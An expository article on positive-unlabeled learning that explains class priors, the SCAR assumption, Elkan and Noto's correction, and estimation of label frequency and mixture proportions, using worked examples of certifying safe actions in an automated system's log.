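# Positive-unlabeled learning: classifying from verified examples of one class and unlabeled data

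## What positive-unlabeled data are

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier to tell two classes apart using verified examples of only one, called the positive class, and unlabeled data that usually contains members of both. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) treats the problem as a special case of two-class classification in which every negative label and some of the positive labels are missing. The name came into use in the early 2000s.

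The positive class can be safe or acceptable behavior, and the negative class unsafe behavior. The verified examples are then cases certified as safe, the unlabeled data are unvetted cases, and the more serious mistake is to accept an unsafe case. In medical and ecological studies, "positive" instead means that a patient has the disease or a site has the species.

### Where such data come from

Many models that predict patients' risk learn from tests that clinicians chose to order. Researchers often label untested patients negative, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) points out that many sepsis prediction models do this by definition. The negative label then covers both patients who tested negative and untested patients, some of whom are ill. Researchers do this partly because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction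 of patients who get tested. But if clinicians test one group less than another group at equal risk, the missed cases will be concentrated in the undertested group. A model trained on those labels can underestimate that group's risk, and clinicians who follow it will keep undertesting the group.

Unlabeled data can contain many positives. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records*, studied 1,329,120 US veterans, of whom 24,625 (1.85%) had a diagnostic code for self-harm. Reviewers read the charts of 97 veterans without a code and found documented self-harm in 39. That proportion does not estimate how common uncoded self-harm is, because the researchers had picked one chart from each one-percentage-point band of a model's predicted probability, from 0.01 to 0.97. After using the review to recalibrate the model, they estimated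 that coded cases make up 23.4% of all documented cases (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%). This estimate is based on a small number of charts and excludes self-harm that no clinician wrote down.

Ecologists have the same difficulty with species sightings. In *OCELOT*, van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026) trained a model of where species occur, using data from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which yielded 2.91 billion usable records. Those records cluster in places that people can easily reach. The researchers write the rate of sightings of a species at a location as the product of how much the species occurs there and how much effort people put into observing it. The rate is zero if either factor is zero, so a place with no sightings may be unsuitable habitat or may never have been visited. They therefore estimate each species' share of the sightings at a place.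 If observers put roughly the same effort into all species, the effort cancels out of the share. The shares describe the mix of species at a site but do not establish whether any particular species lives there. *Hybrid Spatial Representations for Species Distribution Modeling* (2024) describes the task as a multiclass version of PU learning, since each sighting is a presence for one species and an unlabeled point for all the others.

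The third case is a log of everything done by an automated system that, say, makes payments or administers servers. Reviewers open some of the entries, trace their effects, and certify those they can show to have been safe. They never review most entries. An entry without a certificate may be an unsafe action, a safe one that no reviewer opened, or a safe one whose effects the reviewer could not establish. If the reviewers also listed the actions they had proved unsafe, the data would include labeled negatives and would no longer be positive-unlabeled. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, observe that anyone who can get some negative examples can apply supervised learning directly, usually with much better results.

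As Bekker and Davis point out, an unlabeled case in any of these datasets may be negative, or it may be positive but passed over by the labeling process. PU learning normally assumes that every labeled case is positive, so it assumes, for instance, that no reviewer ever certifies an unsafe action. Species records violate this assumption whenever an observer misidentifies a bird.

Learning is possible because unlabeled positives tend to resemble labeled ones in their other features. *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data* looks for sepsis that hospitals failed to code. Its premise is that the symptoms need treatment whether or not anyone records the diagnosis, so the hospital's accounts still include the costs of treatment.

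### The pool as a mixture

Write x for the features of a case, meaning whatever the classifier has to go on. Let p₊(x) be the distribution of features among safe cases and p₋(x) the distribution among unsafe ones. The pool mixes the two:

pᵤ(x) = π p₊(x) + (1 − π) p₋(x)

The number π is the class prior, the share of safe cases in the pool. Bekker and Davis write α for this share. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses π for the share of negatives, so a formula copied from that paper needs π and 1 − π swapped.

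The safe probability η(x) is the chance that a case with features x is safe. By Bayes' rule it is the safe part of the mixture at x divided by the whole:

η(x) = π p₊(x) / pᵤ(x)

Suppose, for example, that actions come in three types, A, B and C, and that type is the only feature. In the pool, 80% of actions are safe. Of the safe actions, 60% are type A, 30% are type B and 10% are type C. Of the unsafe actions, none are type A, 20% are type B and 80% are type C.

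| Type | Share of safe actions, p₊ | Share of unsafe actions, p₋ | Share of the pool, pᵤ | Safe probability, η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 100% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 85.7% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 33.3% |

For type B, the safe part is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the unsafe part is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which gives a pool share of 0.28 and a safe probability of 0.24 / 0.28, or about 0.86. No classifier can do better than this on type B, because it can't tell actions of that type apart and about one in seven is unsafe.

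Two more quantities describe the certificates. The label frequency c is the share of all safe cases that carry one; the 23.4% in the veterans' study is an estimate of this kind. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a safe case with features x carries one, and it may differ from one kind of case to another, because reviewers find some actions easier to verify. The certified cases therefore follow the distribution

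pₗ(x) = (e(x) / c) p₊(x)

Among safe cases, a share p₊(x) has features x, and reviewers certify a fraction e(x) of those. The share of certified cases with features x is therefore pₗ(x) = e(x)p₊(x)/c, where c is the average of e(x) over the safe cases and dividing by it makes the shares add up to one. If e(x) equals c everywhere, an assumption called "selected completely at random" (SCAR), the certified cases are a fair sample of the safe ones and pₗ equals p₊.

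### Neighboring problems

One-class classification also starts from verified examples of a single class, but it doesn't use a pool of unlabeled data. It suits machinery monitoring, where engineers have long recordings of normal running and hardly any of failure. A one-class method learns the region that the verified examples occupy and rejects cases that fall too far outside it.

In the three-type example such a method has only the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to work with. Type C is uncommon among safe actions, so a tight boundary would exclude it. But the same three numbers would turn up if no unsafe action were ever of type C and all of them were of type A. Rarity among safe cases is weak evidence of danger. The pool supplies what is missing: type C makes up 24% of it, and safe actions of type C can account for only 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The other 16 points must be unsafe. Rearranging the mixture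 equation does this subtraction for every type at once:

p₋(x) = (pᵤ(x) − π p₊(x)) / (1 − π)

For A, B and C, the subtraction gives 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the full distribution of unsafe actions, even though nobody has identified any unsafe action. However, it requires a value for π, which is hard to estimate from the same data.

Semi-supervised learning usually combines a large unlabeled set with a small labeled set that covers both classes. Some researchers, including Kumar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, count PU learning as a variety of it, but the lack of labeled negatives changes the work a good deal. Thirty confirmed unsafe actions would be enough to show that most unsafe actions are of type C, and an engineer could run a finished classifier on those thirty to see how many it lets through. With PU data, everything known about unsafe cases is inferred from the difference between two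 distributions, so an error in either distribution or in π carries over into the result.

### One sample or two

PU data arise in two ways, and the difference affects the calculations. In the one-sample setting, there is a single dataset in which only some of the positive examples are labeled. For example, users click on only some of the advertisements that interest them. In the two-sample setting, the verified examples and the unlabeled data are drawn separately. *Presence-Only Data and the EM Algorithm* (Ward, Hastie and colleagues, 2009) describes ecological data of this kind, with one sample of locations where people have seen a species and another from the whole landscape, where its presence is unknown. Bekker and Davis call the two settings single-training-set and case-control.

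Consider a log of 1,000 actions with π = 0.8, so that 800 are safe and 200 unsafe. Reviewers certify a quarter of the safe ones (c = 0.25), which makes 200 certificates. Take those 200 out and 800 actions remain, of which 600 are safe. The remainder is 75% safe, where the log was 80% safe. Wang and colleagues give the general formula for the safe share of the remainder:

(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ)

With these numbers it is 0.6 / 0.8. In the two-sample setting nobody takes anything out of the pool, and it stays at 80%.

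The share of safe actions drops by five percentage points overall, and it also drops within individual types. If reviewers certify safe actions of every type at the same rate, the probability that a type B action is safe falls from 85.7% in the log to 81.8% in the remainder, and for type C it falls from 33.3% to 27.3%. A classifier fitted to the remainder as though it were the full pool will therefore underestimate the probability that new actions are safe.

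Wang and colleagues call the mismatch internal label shift. Many PU methods rely on formulas derived for the two-sample setting. The researchers prove that one widely used estimate of a classifier's error, unbiased when the pool is a true sample of the mixture, is biased on a one-sample remainder. In their experiments, two-sample methods did significantly worse on one-sample data unless corrected for the shift. To estimate accuracy on such data, the researchers put the certified cases back and average over the whole dataset, which restores the original 80% mixture. For the same reason, pᵤ always stands for the full mixture, before anyone removes the certified cases.

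The label frequency c also changes its meaning. In the one-sample log, it is the share of safe actions that reviewers certified. Certified actions make up 20% of the log, and dividing by π gives 0.25. Now suppose someone gathers 200 certified actions from elsewhere and draws a separate pool of 1,000. The combined data contain 1,000 safe actions, 200 of them certified, so c is 0.2. Gathering 400 certified actions instead would raise it to one third. Here c depends on how many examples somebody collected, so it is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone reviews.

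### When to accept a case

Turning the probability that a case is safe into a decision requires assigning a cost to each kind of mistake. The rule in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. Under this rule, it can be right to refuse a case that is probably fine. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large credit card purchase even though the purchase is most likely legitimate.

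Suppose the loss from accepting an unsafe action is nine times the loss from refusing a safe one. If an action is safe with probability η, accepting it has an expected loss of 9(1 − η) and refusing it has one of η. The two are equal at η = 0.9, and above that accepting has the lower expected loss. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, gives the same rule as a cutoff of 1 / (1 + β), where a wrong acceptance has a loss of 1 and a wrong refusal has a loss of β; here β is 1/9. Type A passes at 100%, type B falls short at 85.7%, and type C is far below the cutoff.

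Counting the mistakes in 1,000 actions from the pool gives the same answer.

| Policy | Unsafe actions accepted | Safe actions refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Accept A | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| Accept A and B | 40 | 80 | 440 |
| Accept everything | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |

Accepting A alone gives the lowest total loss but refuses 40% of all safe actions. If the two mistakes were weighted equally, the cutoff would drop to 0.5 and accepting both A and B would give the lowest loss, 120 compared with 320 for A alone. The nine-to-one ratio is a choice, and using a single ratio for all cases is a simplification. In Elkan's credit card example, a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the amount of the purchase, so the bank has to be surer that a large purchase is legitimate before approving it.

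Treating "unlabeled" as "unsafe" also leads to wrong decisions at the cutoff. With c = 0.25 and certificates spread evenly over the safe actions in a single log, 25% of type A actions are certified, as are 21.4% of type B and 8.3% of type C. A classifier trained to separate certified entries from all the others would learn these percentages instead of the probabilities that the actions are safe. With the 0.9 cutoff, it would refuse every action in the log, including the 480 type A actions that are certain to be safe.

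## Labeling completely at random

Each of those percentages, 25%, 21.4% and 8.3%, is a quarter of the probability that an action of that type is safe, and reviewers certified a quarter of the safe actions. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that the probability of being labeled always equals the probability of being positive times a constant, the share of positive cases that are labeled, provided that the labeled cases are a random selection of the positive ones. Most PU methods still depend on that condition.

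### From certificates to safe probabilities

The condition is SCAR, the assumption that e(x) equals c everywhere. Written out in full,

P(labeled | safe, x) = P(labeled | safe) = c, for every x

The condition applies only to safe cases and does not limit c, so reviewers could certify one safe action in two or one in a thousand. Elkan and Noto credit a 1998 paper by F. Denis with first making the assumption explicit.

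The proof takes three lines:

P(labeled | x) = P(safe and labeled | x)

= P(safe | x) × P(labeled | safe, x)

= c η(x)

The first line holds because every labeled case is safe. The second is the product rule of probability, and its last factor equals c under SCAR. Elkan and Noto call a classifier trained to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones a "nontraditional" classifier. If its output g(x) is accurate, g(x) = c η(x), so dividing by c gives the probability that x is safe. *Arbor* (2026), a paper on recognizing images when some labels are too coarse, still describes training on the observed labels and then correcting the output as the standard PU procedure.

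Dividing every output by the same number doesn't change their order. The classifier in the three-type example already ranks A above B and B above C, so anyone who only needs to choose which unvetted actions to review first can use g as it is. Bekker and Davis add in their survey that c is also unnecessary for accepting a fixed share of the safe cases. Under SCAR, a cutoff that passes 90% of held-out certified cases passes about 90% of all safe ones, though it may also pass any number of unsafe ones.

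Accepting when η is above t is equivalent to accepting when g is above ct, so the cutoff has to change. For someone who weights the two mistakes equally, the cutoff moves from 1/2 to c/2, here 0.125, and types A and B pass. The stricter cutoff of 0.9 becomes 0.225, and only type A passes. Since η is at most 1, an accurate g can never exceed c. If reviewers certify fewer than half of the safe cases, a classifier left at the default cutoff of 1/2 will therefore reject every case.

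The correction magnifies errors in g. With c = 0.25, an error of one percentage point in the output becomes an error of four points in the safe probability. Type B's output of 0.214 is only 0.011 below the cutoff, so a small miscalibration could let it through. Elkan and Noto recommend logistic regression, which usually gives accurate probabilities, or recalibrating the scores of methods that don't, such as decision trees and support vector machines.

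All this applies to a single log. Suppose instead that someone draws a pool of 1,000 actions and gathers 400 certified actions separately, 120 of them of type B. The combined data then contain 400 type B actions, of which 360 are safe. The identity still holds for the combined data, with c = 1/3 and g = 0.3 for type B, and dividing gives 90%. But that is the safe probability in the combined data, which the extra certificates have enriched. In the pool it is still 85.7%. To get the pool's figure from n certified cases and a separate pool of m, the conversion is

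η(x) = π × (m / n) × g(x) / (1 − g(x))

which gives 0.8 × 2.5 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.857.

### Estimating c

SCAR does not determine c. The classifier would output 0.25, 0.214 and 0.083 if reviewers certified a quarter of the safe actions and type A were always safe, but also if they certified half of the safe actions and type A were safe only half the time. Elkan and Noto nevertheless propose estimating c from the classifier's outputs on a held-out part of the log. They prefer the simplest estimator, which averages the outputs over the held-out certified cases.

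Their justification is that g(x) must equal c for a labeled case, because a labeled case is certainly safe. This runs together two different probabilities. A certified type B action is certainly safe, but the classifier sees only its features, and of all the actions with those features 85.7% are safe. Its output for that action is 0.214, not 0.25. Averaged over all the certified cases, the output comes to

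c × (average of η over the safe cases) = 0.25 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.857 + 0.1 × 0.333) = 0.2226

or 0.89c. The average is right only if η is 1 for practically every safe case, which means that no unsafe action shares features with a safe one.

| Type | Output g | True safe probability | Dividing by the average, 0.2226 | Dividing by the maximum, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 100% | 112% | 100% |
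| B | 0.214 | 85.7% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| C | 0.083 | 33.3% | 37.4% | 33.3% |

Type B now clears the 0.9 cutoff, and 40 unsafe actions in every 1,000 get through. The estimate of π also rises. Certified cases make up 20% of the log, so the estimate is now 0.2 / 0.2226 = 89.8%, and the apparent share of unsafe actions falls from 20% to about 10%. Type A's probability of 112% is impossible, which is a warning sign, but software that caps probabilities at 100% will hide it. With overlapping classes and an accurate classifier, the average always errs toward accepting too much.

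Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, point out that the theory behind the estimator covers only classes that do not overlap. Later papers often omit this condition. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, call the average valid because SCAR makes the labeled positives representative of all positives. SCAR does make them representative, but the theory does not cover cases where some of them look like negatives.

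*Predicting Scale-Up of Metal-Organic Framework Syntheses with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to recognize which laboratory recipes for a family of porous crystals will work at larger scale. The model's average output on 38 held-out recipes with confirmed scale-up was 0.841, from which the researchers concluded that about 16% of scalable recipes remain hidden among the unlabeled ones. But scalable recipes that resemble unscalable ones would also lower the average, so 16% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, even if the recipes were selected for labeling completely at random (SCAR) and the model's probabilities are accurate. The sample of 38 recipes is also small.

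In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) took eleven fully labeled datasets and hid labels at random, so that SCAR held by construction. Elkan and Noto's method missed the true share of positives by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.08 for Bekker and Davis's own method and 0.09 and 0.10 for the best two of the others. Biased labeling can't explain the gap, so overlap and poor calibration are the likely causes.

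Elkan and Noto also suggest estimating c as the maximum output over the held-out data. In the three-type example this gives c exactly, because type A is purely safe and its output is 0.25. The method works if every case in some region is safe, even if the classes overlap elsewhere. (Some other estimators require only irreducibility, a weaker condition still.) Without such a region, this estimate is also too low. If one type A action in twenty were unsafe, the maximum would be 0.2375, and the estimate for type A would still be 100% safe.

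The maximum is also sensitive to noise because it depends on a single output. Suppose the 480 type A actions fall into 48 narrower kinds of ten actions each, and the classifier reports the certified share of each kind. The true rate is 25% throughout, but there is a 98% chance that reviewers happened to certify five or more of the ten actions in at least one kind. The maximum is then at least 0.5, twice the true c, and dividing by it leaves nearly all type A actions below the cutoff. Bekker and Davis call the maximum "fairly unstable" and use it only as a starting value for their own method. Elkan and Noto prefer the average because averaging over many cases reduces the noise. In a screening system, noise in the maximum mostly leads to refusing safe actions, while overlap biases the average toward accepting unsafe ones.

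### Reweighting the unlabeled cases

Instead of correcting the output, Elkan and Noto can also correct the training data. An unlabeled case with features x is safe with probability

w(x) = ((1 − c) / c) × g(x) / (1 − g(x))

Each certified case enters the new training set as a safe example with weight 1. Each unlabeled case enters twice, once as safe with weight w(x) and once as unsafe with weight 1 − w(x). Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can then train on the result as though the data were fully labeled.

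The weights for types A, B and C are 1, 0.818 and 0.273, the probabilities from the first section that an uncertified action of each type is safe. In a log of 1,000 actions, reviewers certify 60 type B actions and leave 220 uncertified. Those 220 contribute 220 × 0.818 = 180 safe examples, which with the 60 certified ones gives the true total of 240. Counting each certified action as 1 and adding the weights of the rest gives 800 safe actions in the whole log, so π = 0.8. But the weights depend on c, and the averaging estimate of c would give type A actions a weight of 1.16, which is impossible for a probability.

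### The protein-database experiment

Elkan and Noto first tested the average on 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial points drawn from two bell-shaped distributions in the plane. They labeled 20% of the positives. From only 20 held-out labeled points, they estimated c as 0.1928, close to the true 0.2.

Their main test was to find more proteins that belong in TCDB, a specialized database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. Proteins that belong in the database counted as positive. The labeled set was 2,453 TCDB records. The unlabeled set was 4,906 records picked at random from SwissProt, a general protein database, leaving out those already in TCDB. In earlier work the researchers had gone through these by hand and found 348 that belonged in TCDB, so they could check every method against the correct labels.

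They compared four ways of training a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, and tested each by tenfold cross-validation. The benchmark was trained on all the true labels. The rival method, biased SVM, treats unlabeled records as negative but penalizes mistakes on labeled records more heavily, and it tries many settings to find the best penalties. The results include F1, which combines the share of accepted records that are positive and the share of positive records that the classifier accepts. They also include the area under the curve, which is the chance that a method scores a random positive above a random negative.

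| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Area under the curve | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.9600 | 0.9472 | 0.9912 | 1 |
| Dividing by c | 0.9497 | 0.9308 | 0.9895 | 1 |
| Reweighting | 0.9568 | 0.9422 | 0.9899 | 2 |
| Biased SVM | 0.9465 | 0.9279 | 0.9895 | 621 |

The differences are small, though Elkan and Noto argue that they matter in use. If an expert will tolerate 100 wrongly accepted records, reweighting misses 7.6% of the proteins that belong in the database and biased SVM misses 9.6%, a difference of 55 proteins. Reweighting has a much larger advantage in computing time.

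The averaging estimate was within 0.15% of the true c, 0.876 (2,453 / 2,801). But this was an easy case. An area of 0.99 means that the classes hardly overlap, so the average underestimates c only slightly. And because c was so high, the correction only had to move the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.438. The experiment is little evidence that the method works when reviewers have certified a small part of the safe cases and many unsafe cases look just like them. As Elkan and Noto acknowledge, it also used separately drawn samples, although in practical use the two databases would form a single one.

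### Separability

The average would be correct if the two classes were separable, meaning that some classifier among those under consideration tells them apart perfectly. Separability depends on the features, so SCAR, which concerns how reviewers choose positives to label, does not guarantee it. If a payment log records the amount and the recipient but not who authorized the payment, a legitimate payment and a fraudulent one can look identical, and no classifier can separate them.

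When the classes are separable, a simple rule is to pick the classifier that accepts as little of the pool as possible while still accepting every certified case. This requires neither c nor π, and it tolerates uneven labeling. If reviewers certify half of one kind of safe action and a tenth of another, both kinds still contain certificates and unsafe kinds contain none, so the boundary stays the same. "Two-step" methods rely on a similar idea. They first treat unlabeled cases that are very different from the certified ones as reliable negatives, then train an ordinary classifier.

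The rule fails badly in the three-type example. Reviewers certified 20 type C actions, all of them safe, so a classifier that accepts every certified case has to accept type C. It then accepts everything, including all 200 unsafe actions. Methods that assume SCAR can handle this overlap because they use how often certificates occur, not just where. Type C actions are certified at a third of the rate of type A actions.

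According to the survey by Bekker and Davis, two-step methods are better when the classes are far apart, because they are then more robust to departures from SCAR. When the classes are separable but close together, methods based on SCAR are likely to do better. Elkan and Noto's averaging estimate requires both separable classes and SCAR. If both conditions hold, the output is c for every safe case and 0 for every unsafe one, so a single certified case would be enough to find c.

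### When certification would be random

An audit can satisfy SCAR by design. Reviewers pick 250 of the 1,000 log entries at random and investigate each one. About 200 turn out to be safe and get a certificate, while the reviewers don't record the result for the roughly 50 that turn out to be unsafe. This gives the same data as the three-type example, with c = 0.25.

Someone running such an audit doesn't need to estimate c, because it is the audit rate. If they kept the 50 failures, they would also see that about 20% of the log is unsafe. The pass-only audit therefore matters mostly when the failures are missing. Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results, meaning those of ill patients.

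Sometimes the reviewer can't reach a verdict. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, study a learner that chooses which cases to send to an expert. The expert confirms a positive case with a fixed probability ω and otherwise gives no answer. They treat this as equivalent to SCAR. In such an audit, c is the audit rate times ω, so reviewers who open half the log and verify half of the safe entries they open again produce c = 0.25. If they don't know ω, the audit rate still gives an upper limit on c, here 0.5. Dividing the outputs by that limit gives a lower limit on each safe probability: 50% for type A, 43% for type B and 17% for type C. These figures are very cautious, but underestimating safety does less harm than overestimating it.

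Choosing entries for review at random isn't sufficient, because ω must also be the same for every kind of safe action. Safe actions that look dangerous are probably harder to verify, and if so, a smaller share of them will be certified.

Many organizations would inspect risky actions more often instead of using a lottery, which makes sense. Suppose reviewers open 10% of the type A and type B entries and 50% of the type C entries, and certify every safe one they open. The outputs become 0.1, 0.086 and 0.167 for types A, B and C, and the classifier now ranks type C, the most dangerous, first. Mansouri and colleagues note that random checks within one region yield a random sample of the positives in that region only. Comparisons between regions then reflect the inspection policy as well as the risk.

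Researchers sometimes say SCAR holds when their own description of the labeling contradicts it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) treats the detection of claims worth fact-checking as an instance of SCAR, but notes that annotators tend to label only claims they find very clearly worth checking. If so, borderline claims are less likely to be labeled, which violates SCAR. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) calls the assumption strong and "usually not realistic in practice".

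In medical follow-up studies, patients are labeled only if their illness appears before the study ends, so SCAR holds only if the time to diagnosis is unrelated to the patients' features. Weng and Engelhard simulated 4,000 patients, half of whom would eventually fall ill, and half of those were diagnosed too late to be labeled. When the time to diagnosis depended on features, methods based on SCAR did substantially worse than methods that correctly modeled the labeling. When it did not, almost all the methods reached the same area under the curve, 0.90, the highest the data allowed.

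## Estimating the share of positives in the unlabeled pool

In a single log, the certified share equals c times π, so anyone who knows c, for instance from an audit with a known rate, can calculate π. Otherwise, researchers must estimate π by comparing the pool with the certified cases, and this comparison does not determine π without an assumption about the unsafe cases. Nearly all the methods also assume SCAR, since uneven certification would distort the comparison.

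### Two explanations of the same pool

In the three-type example, 80% of the pool is safe, and the unsafe actions are split among types A, B and C in shares of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose instead that only half of the pool is safe and that the unsafe shares are 0.36, 0.26 and 0.38. Type A still makes up 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48 of the pool, and types B and C still make up 0.28 and 0.24.

| Type | Share of certificates | Share of the pool | Safe probability if π = 0.8 | Safe probability if π = 0.5 |
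|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.48 | 100% | 62.5% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.28 | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.24 | 33.3% | 20.8% |

The certificates also look the same in both cases. If a log of 1,000 actions has 200 certificates, reviewers certified 25% of the safe actions if π is 0.8 and 40% if π is 0.5. More data wouldn't distinguish the cases, because both produce the same frequencies. But with the 0.9 cutoff, type A passes if π is 0.8 and nothing passes if π is 0.5.

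*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) gives the general construction, which goes back to a 2010 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott. Given any split of the pool into safe and unsafe cases, we can relabel as unsafe a slice of the safe cases that has the same mix of features as all of them. This lowers the safe share by the size of the slice without changing the pool. Relabeling 30% of the pool this way turns the 80% version of the example into the 50% version. The slice can include every safe case, so separately collected certificates set no lower limit on π. In a single log, the lower limit is the share of entries with a certificate, here 20%.

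### The maximal proportion

The data do set an upper limit. If π were 0.85, the subtraction from the first section would give type A an unsafe share of (0.48 − 0.85 × 0.6) / 0.15, or −20%, which is impossible. The maximal proportion κ is the largest value of π for which the subtraction leaves no negative shares. It equals the smallest ratio between a feature's share of the pool and its share of the safe cases:

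κ = smallest value of pᵤ(x) / p₊(x), over all x that safe cases can have

For A, B and C, the ratios are 0.8, 0.933 and 2.4, so κ is 0.8. With continuous features, the ratio may approach its lower limit without reaching it, and κ is then that limit.

To see that π never exceeds κ, divide the mixture equation by p₊(x):

pᵤ(x) / p₊(x) = π + (1 − π) × p₋(x) / p₊(x)

The last term can't be negative, so every ratio, including the smallest one, κ, is at least π. Setting π equal to κ gives unsafe shares that are all zero or more and add up to one, so every value from 0 to κ is consistent with a pool and a separate set of certificates.

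The same equation gives the size of the gap, which Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, write as

κ = π + (1 − π) × (smallest value of p₋(x) / p₊(x))

They also show that the highest safe probability of any case is π / κ. The largest output of an accurate classifier is c times that probability, or cπ / κ. Dividing the certified share of the log, cπ, by that output gives κ, so Elkan and Noto's maximum is another way to estimate κ and gives π only when the two are equal.

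### Irreducibility and anchor sets

κ equals π exactly when the smallest value of p₋(x) / p₊(x) is zero. This condition is irreducibility: the unsafe distribution cannot itself be written as a mixture that contains the safe distribution. In other words, some kinds of safe case must be so characteristic that unsafe cases almost never look like them, which brings the highest safe probability to 100%.

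An anchor set is a region of the feature space where safe cases occur and unsafe cases never do. Type A is an anchor set in the original example. An anchor set guarantees irreducibility, but irreducibility can hold without one. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread and different means. As the feature value moves from the unsafe mean past the safe one, the ratio of unsafe to safe cases tends to zero without ever reaching it.

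If the unsafe cases are more widely spread than the safe ones, irreducibility fails, because the unsafe density exceeds the safe density far out on both sides. If the unsafe distribution has twice the standard deviation of the safe one, and the means are three safe standard deviations apart, the ratio of unsafe to safe density never falls below 0.11. With the means six standard deviations apart, the minimum is about 0.001, so the failure hardly matters once the classes are well separated. But "unsafe" often covers many different problems, so the unsafe class may well be the more spread out of the two.

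In an overlapping version of the three-type example, the unsafe actions fall on A, B and C with shares 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The true π is still 0.8, but no type is purely safe any more.

| Type | Share of the pool | Ratio to certificates | True safe probability | Safe probability using κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.867 | 92.3% | 100% |
| B | 0.28 | 0.933 | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| C | 0.20 | 2.0 | 40.0% | 43.3% |

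The smallest ratio is 0.867, so anyone who takes κ for π will believe that type A is certainly safe and will accept type B at the 0.9 cutoff. In 1,000 actions, accepting A and B lets through 80 unsafe actions, compared with 40 for A alone. If accepting an unsafe action counts nine times as much as refusing a safe one, the total loss rises from 680 to 800, the same as refusing everything. No one could detect the mistake from the data, because the same pool would arise if π really were 0.867 and the unsafe shares were 0, 0.15 and 0.85.

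Because κ is never below π, using it in place of π never underestimates the probability that a case is safe. It multiplies each probability by κ / π. The inflation is mild here because most of the pool is safe, but it is worst when most of the pool is unsafe, which is also when caution matters most. If only 20% of the pool were safe, with the same unsafe shares, κ would be 0.467. Type A would then be 43% safe, but the estimate would still be 100%.

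Zhu and colleagues describe applications where irreducibility is implausible. In gamma-ray detection, the aim is to estimate what share of recorded particles came from a source such as cesium-137. Background radiation usually covers a wider range of energies than the source, so no energy is unique to the source. In marketing, even the customer whose details best predict a purchase is not certain to buy. The payment log that doesn't record who authorized a payment has the same problem if fraud can imitate every kind of legitimate payment.

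### Estimating κ from samples

With finite samples the ratios are noisy, and the smallest of many noisy ratios tends to be too small. Blanchard, Lee and Scott dealt with this in 2010 by adding a safety margin. Their estimator, as Blanchard and colleagues review it, works on regions of the feature space instead of single points:

1. Choose a family of regions, and calculate how far any region's share of a sample could plausibly be from its true share. The margin grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks with the sample size.
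2. For each region, add the margin to its share of the pool and subtract the corresponding margin from its share of the certificates.
3. Divide the enlarged pool share by the reduced certificate share, and keep the smallest result.
4. Repeat with more and more complex families, widening the margins slightly each time, and keep the smallest result overall.

With high probability the result is at or above κ, and it converges to κ as both samples grow, whatever the two distributions are. However, the margins are very wide. For regions made up of whole types, 200 certificates give a margin of more than 0.9, which makes the estimate useless. Even with a million certificates and a million pool entries, the margin is about 0.02, and the estimate for the original example would be roughly 0.87 instead of 0.8, high enough for type B to pass the cutoff. An upper limit on κ is also an upper limit on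 π, but someone worried about accepting unsafe cases needs a lower limit.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott also proved that no estimator of κ can converge at a fixed rate for all distributions. To see why, suppose that in the overlapping version one safe action in 10,000 is of a fourth type, D, and no unsafe action is. Type D is then an anchor set with a ratio of 0.8, so κ is exactly 0.8. But a sample of 200 certificates and 1,000 pool entries has about a 90% chance of containing no type D action, and without one the estimate would be around 0.867. A large enough sample would include type D, but whatever the sample size, another type could be so rare that the sample would probably miss it.

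Clayton Scott proved a rate in 2015 under a stronger condition than irreducibility. Blanchard and colleagues (Scott is one of them) state the condition as follows: the region where safe cases can occur must not lie entirely inside the region where unsafe cases can occur. This is close to requiring an anchor set. The two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread fail the condition, while the example with type D meets it. If one of the regions that the estimator considers picks out cases that only safe actions can be, the error of the 2010 estimator is, with high probability, at most a constant times

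√(log n₊ / n₊) + √(log nᵤ / nᵤ)

where n₊ and nᵤ are the numbers of certificates and pool entries. A hundred times as much data, going from 1,000 to 100,000 of each, reduces this about eightfold. When certificates are scarce, enlarging the pool only removes the smaller term. The constant depends on the distributions and can be very large if the purely safe region is small, as with type D.

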